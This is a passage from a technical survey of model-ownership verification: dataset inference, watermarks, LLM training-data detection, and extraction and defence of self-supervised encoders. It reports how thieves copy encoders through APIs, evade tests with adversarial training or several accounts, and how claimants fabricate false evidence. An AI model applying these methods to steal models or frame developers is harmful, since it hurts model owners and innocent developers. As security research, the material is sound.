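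For a fairer test, Szyller and colleagues split the standard training images in half. They trained the victim model on one half and the independent model on the other, and otherwise used the original code. With ten private images, Blind Walk wrongly flagged the independent model as stolen, with p-values of about 10^-8 on CIFAR-10 and 10^-2 on CIFAR-100. Revealing more images made the false positive stronger. Using a larger regressor or training it on more varied data did not solve the problem.

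The reason is not obvious, since both the private and the public images were new to the independent model and it should have treated them alike. Szyller and colleagues offer a proof that models trained on the same kind of data tend to have similar margins. But dataset inference compares two sets of images on one model, so similarity between models does not by itself explain the result. Their experiment supports their case better than the proof does.

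They also returned to the linear classifier. The success formula assumes that the owner uses all m training points, but an owner wants to reveal only a few private records. With k points, the probability of a false positive becomes

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m))).

For D = 900 and m = 50,000, the false-positive rate is about 0.44 when the owner reveals 10 points, 0.07 with 1,000 and 0.0004 with 5,000. The owner would have to reveal several thousand points. Szyller and colleagues consider 900 noise features unrealistic, because that much noise would ruin the classifier's accuracy if the useful signal is weak. With D = 10, the false-positive rate is still 0.31 after the owner reveals 10,000 points.

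This calculation assumes that the owner accuses whenever the measured gap exceeds half the expected one. A t-test with a threshold of 0.01 would instead return "inconclusive" for nearly all independent linear models and most stolen ones. The formula therefore shows that ten points carry little information in this setting, but not that the actual procedure would accuse 44% of innocent developers.

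A thief can also evade the test by training the copy on images altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. This moves the decision boundary away from all images and hides the difference between private and public ones. Szyller and colleagues gave the thief the owner's full training set, which should make the theft easy to detect. But with ten private images, the p-values were 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. Letting Blind Walk take up to four times as many steps did not help. Adversarial training also lowered the copy's accuracy, from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

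### Dishonest claimants

The discussion so far assumes an honest owner. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied claimants who fabricate evidence against a model they know to be independent. They made false claims harder by requiring the claimant to register the evidence, with a timestamp, before the accused model existed.

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others trained for the same task, and the claimant exploits this. To fake a watermark, the claimant alters images until their own model assigns a chosen wrong label, then registers the images as the watermark. Independent models then tend to give the same wrong label. To fake dataset inference, the claimant alters their own training images to lie unusually far from the decision boundary. The altered images also lie far from the boundary in other models, so the regressor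 finds the expected difference in those models too. Training a few extra models and altering the images to work on all of them makes the fakes more reliable.

Liu and colleagues tested six schemes, including the CleverHans Lab's entangled watermarks and dataset inference. Both of these failed on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, an independent model with a different design and different training data gave the fake entangled watermark's label 69.3% of the time, above the strictest threshold of 64.0%, which was based on the responses of real copies. The attack also worked against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. An unmanipulated dataset inference test found no effect, while the manipulated one produced an effect of 99.9% on the normalised scale. Preparing the fake evidence took less than 20 minutes, not counting the extra models.

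The thresholds give another reason to doubt dataset inference. To set them, Liu and colleagues ran the test honestly on independent models and on real copies. On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring independent model reached 90.0%, while the lowest-scoring copy reached 72.8%. The scores also overlapped on the other two datasets, so no threshold could have separated all the copies from all the independent models. This overlap agrees with the earlier finding of false positives, although all four researchers behind that finding also worked on this study.

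A judge could train several independent models and reject any evidence that would implicate all of them. The judge could also choose the marked images for watermarks, but this does not work for dataset inference because the claimant may have manipulated the training data beforehand. Developers can protect themselves from false accusations with adversarial training, though it also helps thieves avoid detection. In one test on CIFAR-10, it reduced false matches from 94.3% to 32.5% and accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

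In 2021 the lab also proposed a different kind of evidence, called proof-of-learning. The owner keeps a log of the training run, including intermediate weights and the order of the data, and a verifier repeats selected steps to check it. Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and others soon showed how to forge such logs with less computation than training requires, and in 2023 members of the lab described more forgeries that take little computation.

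### Did a language model train on these texts?

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted dataset inference, which was designed to detect copied models, for use in copyright disputes. Their version tests whether a language model's training data included a given collection of texts, such as an author's books. Their experiments did not cover models distilled from another model's answers, which American companies accuse their Chinese competitors of making.

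Maini and colleagues first showed that membership inference on single passages was less successful than earlier studies had suggested. One well-known method, Min-K% Prob, scores a passage using the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. It achieved an AUC of about 0.7 at distinguishing Wikipedia articles in the training data from articles written after the model was trained. (The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance.) When both groups of articles came from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5. When they replaced the training articles with older articles that the model had never seen, the AUC was again 0.7, which showed that the method had been detecting the age of the articles.

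Dataset inference requires two collections from the author: published texts the developer may have used, and comparable texts the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. An arbiter computes 52 membership scores for each text from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words. The arbiter then fits a linear regression on half of the texts to find which scores best distinguish the two collections, and runs a t-test on the other half to check whether the combined score still distinguishes them.

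Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below the lenient threshold of 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile, and often below 10^-30. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. When both collections came from unseen data, the p-value always exceeded 0.1, so there were no false positives.

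### The need for comparable unseen texts

The test works only if the two collections come from the same distribution. Otherwise it may detect differences in topic or style, as Min-K% Prob detected age. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) showed how strict this condition is by randomly splitting a single blogger's posts into two collections. The test still falsely indicated that a model had trained on posts it had never seen, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A separate classifier could hardly tell the two collections apart, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. Because each post has its own subject and vocabulary, even a random split can leave a small imbalance, which was enough to produce a false accusation. A dishonest author could create a larger imbalance on purpose.

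Comparable texts may also be impossible to find. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that the source of the original texts may no longer be available. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to control the rate of false identifications, but it also needs texts that the model was definitely not trained on. In tests on language models' later training stages, *WildTrace* (2026) found that detection was most accurate with comparable reference texts, which are rarely available in practice.

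Zhao and colleagues propose generating the unseen texts. They split the author's texts into short passages and train a generator on some of them. The generator then writes a new ending for each remaining passage, and these endings serve as the unseen texts. Since synthetic text still differs slightly from real text, they train two classifiers to distinguish the real endings from the generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores make the second classifier more accurate than the first, the suspect model was probably trained on the originals.

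With a threshold of 0.05, the test gave the right answer for the blog and for all 16 parts of the Pile it was tried on. The margin was thin for four parts that the model had not trained on. Their p-values were between 0.06 and 0.09, so the 2024 threshold would have led to false accusations.

Outside these conditions, both versions are much less reliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested them and a third method of detecting training data on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. The 2024 test was right in 28 of 32 cases on the Pile, but it wrongly identified parts of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as training data for the OLMo 2 models. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect this happened because the benchmarks' training and test questions differ in difficulty or style. The synthetic version was right in 12 of 32 cases when the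 generator had only 2,000 documents to learn from, and in 23 of 32 when it had nearly all the data.

A more exact solution uses random strings that already occur in the texts. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, which are common in code and online forums. Anyone can generate more strings of the same kind, so there is no limit on comparable data that the model was not trained on. For each real string, the method generates 127 new ones and ranks all 128 by how strongly the model's outputs suggest it was trained on them. If the model was not trained on the real string, that string is equally likely to land in any position. If the real strings land near the top more often than chance would predict, the model was probably trained on them.

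With 100 real strings and a threshold of 0.01, Rossi and colleagues correctly identified every part of the training data they tested, on three Pythia models and one OLMo model. None of the seven tests on unseen data gave a false positive. The new strings must have exactly the same format as the real ones, because even a difference in capitalisation can cause false accusations.

The method also needs texts that contain such strings. A set of school mathematics problems had none, so Rossi and colleagues changed the numbers in each problem and recalculated the answer. The test gave a p-value of about 10^-6 for a model they had trained on 100 of the original problems. Most novels and essays contain neither hashes nor interchangeable numbers, so their writers still depend on unpublished drafts or synthetic text.

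## Copying and defending self-supervised encoders

An encoder turns an input into a vector of numbers called a representation. Companies such as OpenAI and Cohere sell representations through APIs, and customers use them to build their own models. For example, a customer who wants to sort photographs of clothing can submit the photographs and train a small classifier on the vectors the API returns.

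Encoders usually learn from unlabelled data through self-supervised training, in which the training task is made from the data itself. In SimCLR, a common method for images, the owner makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping it and changing its colours. The encoder learns to give similar representations to versions of the same picture and dissimilar ones to versions of different pictures, an approach called contrastive learning. During training, a small extra network called the projection head processes the representations before they are compared. Owners usually discard the head afterwards.

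A representation gives an attacker much more to learn from than a label does. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. The encoders in the lab's experiments return 512 or 2,048 numbers of 32 bits each, or 16,384 or 65,536 bits in total. Much of this is redundant, but an attacker can also compare the vectors to see how similarly the encoder represents any two images.

### Extracting an encoder

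In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) found that the simplest attack, direct extraction, generally worked best. The attacker trains a new network of similar design on the victim's outputs, as when copying a classifier, except that the outputs are representations. Training reduces a loss function that measures how far the copy's representation of an image differs from the victim's.

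The choice of loss matters a great deal. Mean squared error compares the two vectors number by number. InfoNCE, the loss used in SimCLR, also compares the copy's vector for an image with the victim's vectors for other images. For image i it is

−log [ exp(sim(aᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(aᵢ, vₖ)/τ) ],

where aᵢ is the copy's vector, vᵢ the victim's, sim their similarity and τ a scaling constant. The loss is low when aᵢ is closer to vᵢ than to the victim's other vectors. The soft nearest neighbour loss, which entangled watermarks maximise to mix two groups, has a similar effect when the attacker minimises it.

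An attacker can also try to rebuild the discarded projection head and train the copy through it. This requires guessing how the owner altered the images during training. The table compares the methods using 9,000 queries to an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. To measure accuracy, the researchers froze each encoder and trained a single linear layer on its representations for each task.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
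|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Direct copy, soft nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Direct copy, InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Direct copy, mean squared error | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| Direct copy, Wasserstein distance | 63.9% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Copy through a rebuilt head | 59.9% | 52.8% | 56.3% |
| Copy with access to the real head | 75.6% | 65.0% | 69.8% |

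The queries came from CIFAR-10's test set, which has only 10,000 images, so the CIFAR-10 scores may partly reflect images used to train the copies. STL10 (another set of everyday objects) and SVHN don't have this problem, and the best copies' scores on them also came close to the victim's or exceeded them.

Copying an encoder trained on ImageNet was harder. The attacker here used InfoNCE and sent ImageNet training images.

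| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 90.33% | 71.45% | 94.9% | 79.39% | 91.9% |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 65.2% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| Copy, 100,000 queries | 68.1% | 38.9% | 63.1% | 61.5% | 89.0% |
| Copy, 250,000 queries | 80.0% | 57.0% | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.2% |

With 250,000 queries, about a fifth of the number of images the victim had trained on, the copy almost matched the victim on Fashion-MNIST but was 14 points behind on CIFAR-100. Fashion-MNIST is a poor measure of how well an encoder was stolen because even a bad encoder does well on it. One copy trained with mean squared error scored 82.1% on Fashion-MNIST but 13.1% on STL10, where random guessing scores 10%.

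Dziedzic and colleagues also tested whether access to representations makes theft easier. They added a classifier to the CIFAR-10 encoder and trained a copy using the labels it returned. After further training on the task, this copy reached 66.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.5% for a copy made from representations. The gap was much larger on SVHN, a task the classifier was not built for, at 38.1% against 69.6%.

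### Why the earlier defences do not carry over

Encoders lack the labels that entangled watermarks need and the decision boundaries that dataset inference relies on. Dziedzic and colleagues instead compared the training loss on private and public images, but the difference was much smaller than in classifiers. They suspect that encoders memorise less because their training images are heavily altered.

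Calibrated proof of work needs a model of normal customers' queries, but an encoder serves so many purposes that almost any image could come from an honest customer. It also uses votes for labels to set the amount of work required, and encoders don't output labels. Methods that look for suspicious queries also struggle to identify attackers, since direct extraction works with ordinary photographs. They could still catch an attacker who sends two altered versions of each image to rebuild the projection head.

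In a simple test, adding random noise to the representations lowered a stolen copy's performance by up to 10% and honest users' performance by 1% to 2%. A more targeted method adds noise that harms copying but not legitimate use. To calculate this noise, the owner would have to know how each customer intends to use the representations. Proof-of-learning applies to encoders unchanged and has the same weakness to forgery.

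### A watermark based on rotation

Dziedzic and colleagues considered watermarks the most promising option and designed one that needs no labels. The owner chooses a private alteration, in this case rotation, that is not used in normal contrastive training. The owner makes two versions of each image, one rotated by 0 to 180 degrees and the other by 180 to 360. A small network, the augmentation predictor, learns to predict the range of the rotation from the representation. The encoder is trained alongside this network, so the encoder's representations come to contain this information.

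To test a suspect, the owner feeds its representations of rotated images to the same predictor. An independent encoder should score about 50%, which is chance. Copies of the CIFAR-10 encoder exceeded the independent model's success rate by 7 percentage points after 10,000 queries and by 11 after 50,000. The differences are small, but over many images they gave p-values of about 10^-13 and 10^-21. Results on SVHN were similar.

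The method assumes that independent encoders do not reveal rotation in the same way. This is doubtful because predicting rotation is an established form of self-supervised training, which a competitor might have used innocently. The method also assumes that a thief cannot guess the private alteration and remove its traces without about as much work as training a new encoder. Dziedzic and colleagues call both assumptions heavy and leave attacks by an informed thief to future work. The owner of an existing encoder would also have to retrain it to add the watermark.

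### Dataset inference without decision boundaries

A second paper from the lab, *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022), avoids retraining. It adapts dataset inference to compare the distributions of an encoder's representations of private and fresh data.

The test has four steps:

1. An arbitrator splits the private training data into two parts.
2. The arbitrator runs the first part through the suspect encoder and fits a Gaussian mixture to the resulting vectors. This model describes their distribution as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, p(h) = Σₖ wₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ), where each cluster k has a weight, a centre and a spread.
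3. The arbitrator runs the second part and a set of test data through the same encoder, and calculates how likely each vector is under the mixture.
4. A t-test checks whether the private data has a higher average log-likelihood than the test data. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of theft, and anything else is inconclusive.

The mixtures had 10 clusters for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 50 for ImageNet. The table gives the p-values, each an average of three trials.

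| Suspect encoder | CIFAR-10 victim | SVHN victim | ImageNet victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 6 × 10^-82 | 3 × 10^-125 | 6 × 10^-14 |
| Copy made with SVHN images | 0.040 | 6 × 10^-41 | 0.0003 |
| Copy made with CIFAR-10 images | 9 × 10^-7 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Copy made with STL10 images | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Copy made with ImageNet images | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.00003 |
| Independent, trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.075 |
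| Independent, trained on SVHN (CIFAR-10 for the SVHN victim) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The test classified every encoder correctly, but some only narrowly. One copy had a p-value of 0.040 and one independent encoder had 0.075, on either side of the threshold. The independent encoders were also easy cases, because their training datasets differed from the victim's. The original dataset inference method had wrongly flagged independent models as stolen when their training data was of the same kind as the victim's.

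More queries generally made a copy easier to identify, but the trend was uneven. For copies of the ImageNet encoder made with CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was 0.003 after 9,000 queries, about 10^-20 after 10,000, 0.09 after 30,000 and 0.0001 after 50,000. The p-value at 10,000 queries is lower than the victim's own, so either the results are very noisy or that value is an error. With STL10 images, the test was still inconclusive at 50,000 queries and succeeded only at 100,000.

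A thief can disguise a stolen encoder by shuffling the numbers in each vector, inserting zeros or applying a linear transformation. These changes hardly affect customers, who train their own classifiers on the vectors. The test still detected the theft, with p-values below 0.01, because the arbitrator fits the mixture to the suspect's own output, so a disguise changes the vectors for private and test data in the same way.

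Dziedzic and colleagues also proposed two scores for how closely a copy matches the victim, as a counterpart to fidelity. The first is the average cosine similarity between the two encoders' vectors for the same images. It was between 0.39 and 0.95 for undisguised copies and below 0.01 for independent encoders, but shuffling reduced a copy's score to almost zero. The second estimates mutual information, or how much one encoder's output reveals about the other's:

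I = H(victim) + H(suspect) − H(victim, suspect),

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied the output is. This score withstood shuffling but separated the groups less clearly. On a scale from 0 for an untrained network to 1 for the victim itself, copies of the SVHN encoder scored 0.94 to 0.96 and independent encoders 0.90.

The arbitrator, which might be a law enforcement agency, needs the victim's training data and full access to both encoders. The private and test data must also be comparable. SVHN's standard training and test sets were not comparable, so the researchers had to merge and re-split them.

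### Adding noise as a user explores more

Watermarks and dataset inference help only after a theft. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, by Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), aims to stop the copying while it happens. The work came from outside the CleverHans Lab, at Warsaw University of Technology, the Polish research institute IDEAS NCBR, the company Tooploox and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Two of its five authors, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic, had worked on dataset inference for encoders in Toronto.

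B4B relies on a difference between customers and thieves. A customer with one task sends similar images, whose representations occupy a small region of the space of possible vectors. A thief who wants the whole encoder has to explore much more of it. The service divides the space into 4,096 buckets with a hash function that tends to put similar vectors together, and records the fraction c that each user has reached. It then adds random noise with standard deviation

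σ = λ · (exp(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1).

With the chosen settings of λ = 10^-6, α = 1 and β = 0.8, a user who has filled 30% of the buckets gets noise of about 0.0002, rising to 0.006 at 50% and 1 at 80%. Noise of about 0.5 makes the representations useless for the tasks tested. On those tasks, 50,000 queries filled less than 30% of the buckets, while 100,000 queries with ImageNet images filled about 80%.

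The defence barely affected honest users, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.41% to 90.24%. For an attacker who sent 50,000 ImageNet images, it reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from 65.2% to 35.7%. Sending 100,000 images produced an even less accurate copy, at 12.0% compared with 68.1% without the defence.

A thief could open several accounts and explore a small region from each. B4B therefore transforms every user's vectors differently, for example by shuffling them, so the thief must learn to translate between accounts. To learn this, the thief in the experiments spent 10,000 queries per account on images sent from both accounts. Two accounts with 50,000 queries each produced a copy with 39.6% accuracy, and six accounts sharing 100,000 queries produced one with 26.6%.

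A thief who used fewer queries might do better. The main experiment used affine transformations, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant. For vectors of 2,048 numbers, 2,049 suitable shared queries are in principle enough to work out such a mapping exactly if there is no noise, and there is very little noise while coverage is low. An honest customer with very varied images would also receive noisy answers.

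In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can partly undo simpler defences that round, truncate or add fixed noise to representations. They trained networks to recognise the alteration and restore the original vectors, which raised the accuracy of stolen copies by up to 24.63 points. They did not test this on B4B.

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) applied the same idea to graph neural networks, which work on data such as social or citation networks. It measured coverage by how many communities, or tightly connected groups, a user's queries had reached. On a network of academic papers, the defence cut one stolen copy's accuracy from 88.5% to 36.9%, while accuracy for users who stayed within one community fell by less than three points. Fixed noise was either too weak to stop the theft or so strong that it ruined the model for everyone.

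### Later tests

The lab's dataset inference method for encoders did badly in an independent comparison. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the method could identify encoders trained on a given dataset. The method identified only 20% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 30% of those trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It also missed all ten encoders trained on the full ImageNet, with p-values between 0.15 and 0.99.

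These encoders had trained on the data directly, which should be easier to detect than copying through queries. The results also conflict with those in the original paper. The two studies each tested an ImageNet encoder made with the same training method, SimSiam, and obtained p-values of 6 × 10^-14 and 0.56. Dziedzic and colleagues had tuned the test's settings on each victim, which may explain part of the difference.

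The comparison found no false positives, even for encoders trained on the other half of the same dataset. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless criticises the encoder test for false positives, citing earlier work by others. *Holmes* (2025) confirms that problem for the original dataset inference on classifiers. For encoders, the direct evidence points to missed thefts instead, although a test that rarely flags any encoder as stolen will also produce few false positives.

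Xie and colleagues developed an alternative to the lab's test that uses two effects of contrastive training. An encoder gives more similar representations to different crops of an image if it trained on that image. The similarities between pairs of training images also change less when the images are cropped. The owner measures both effects on the suspect encoder and on a reference encoder that never saw the data, then compares the results with a t-test. The method gave the right answer in every case on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and identified all ten ImageNet encoders. It used 0.1% of ImageNet and took 293 seconds, compared with 10,014 seconds for the lab's test.

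The alternative does not work on masked models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image or text. *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how easily a separate network can reconstruct the missing parts of a representation. This test identified all 14 masked image encoders trained on ImageNet, with p-values from about 10^-6 to 0.03. The lab's test identified none of the masked encoders trained on two smaller subsets. The innocent cases involved clearly different datasets, such as photographs of food, so they provide little evidence about false accusations between competitors with similar data.

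Both new tests detect the use of a dataset, which is not the same as copying an encoder. Jiang and colleagues point out that the contrastive effect appears in every model trained on the data. If the dataset is public, a positive result cannot show whose encoder a suspect copied.

Like dataset inference, the tests also need comparable unseen data. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) created a substitute for such data in tests of image generators by having another model redraw the owner's images. It then estimated what fraction of the originals the suspect had used. The average error was below 0.1 for most of the five generators. The experiments excluded cases where the suspect had used none of the images, so the results do not show how the method performs when the developer is innocent.

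A thief may also hide a stolen encoder's representations by building it into a finished product. The rotation watermark and the lab's dataset inference both require access to these representations, so Jiang and colleagues designed a watermark that can also be detected in the confidence scores of a classifier built on the encoder. The contrastive test can also use these scores, and it identified an ImageNet encoder even after Xie and colleagues had turned it into a CIFAR-10 classifier.

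*UniReFP* (2026) reports that some existing ownership checks fail when a classifier is converted into a system that locates or outlines objects, because the form of the output changes. *RandMark* (2026) describes a watermark in the internal representations of two widely used encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. The watermark remained detectable after further training for classification and for outlining objects.
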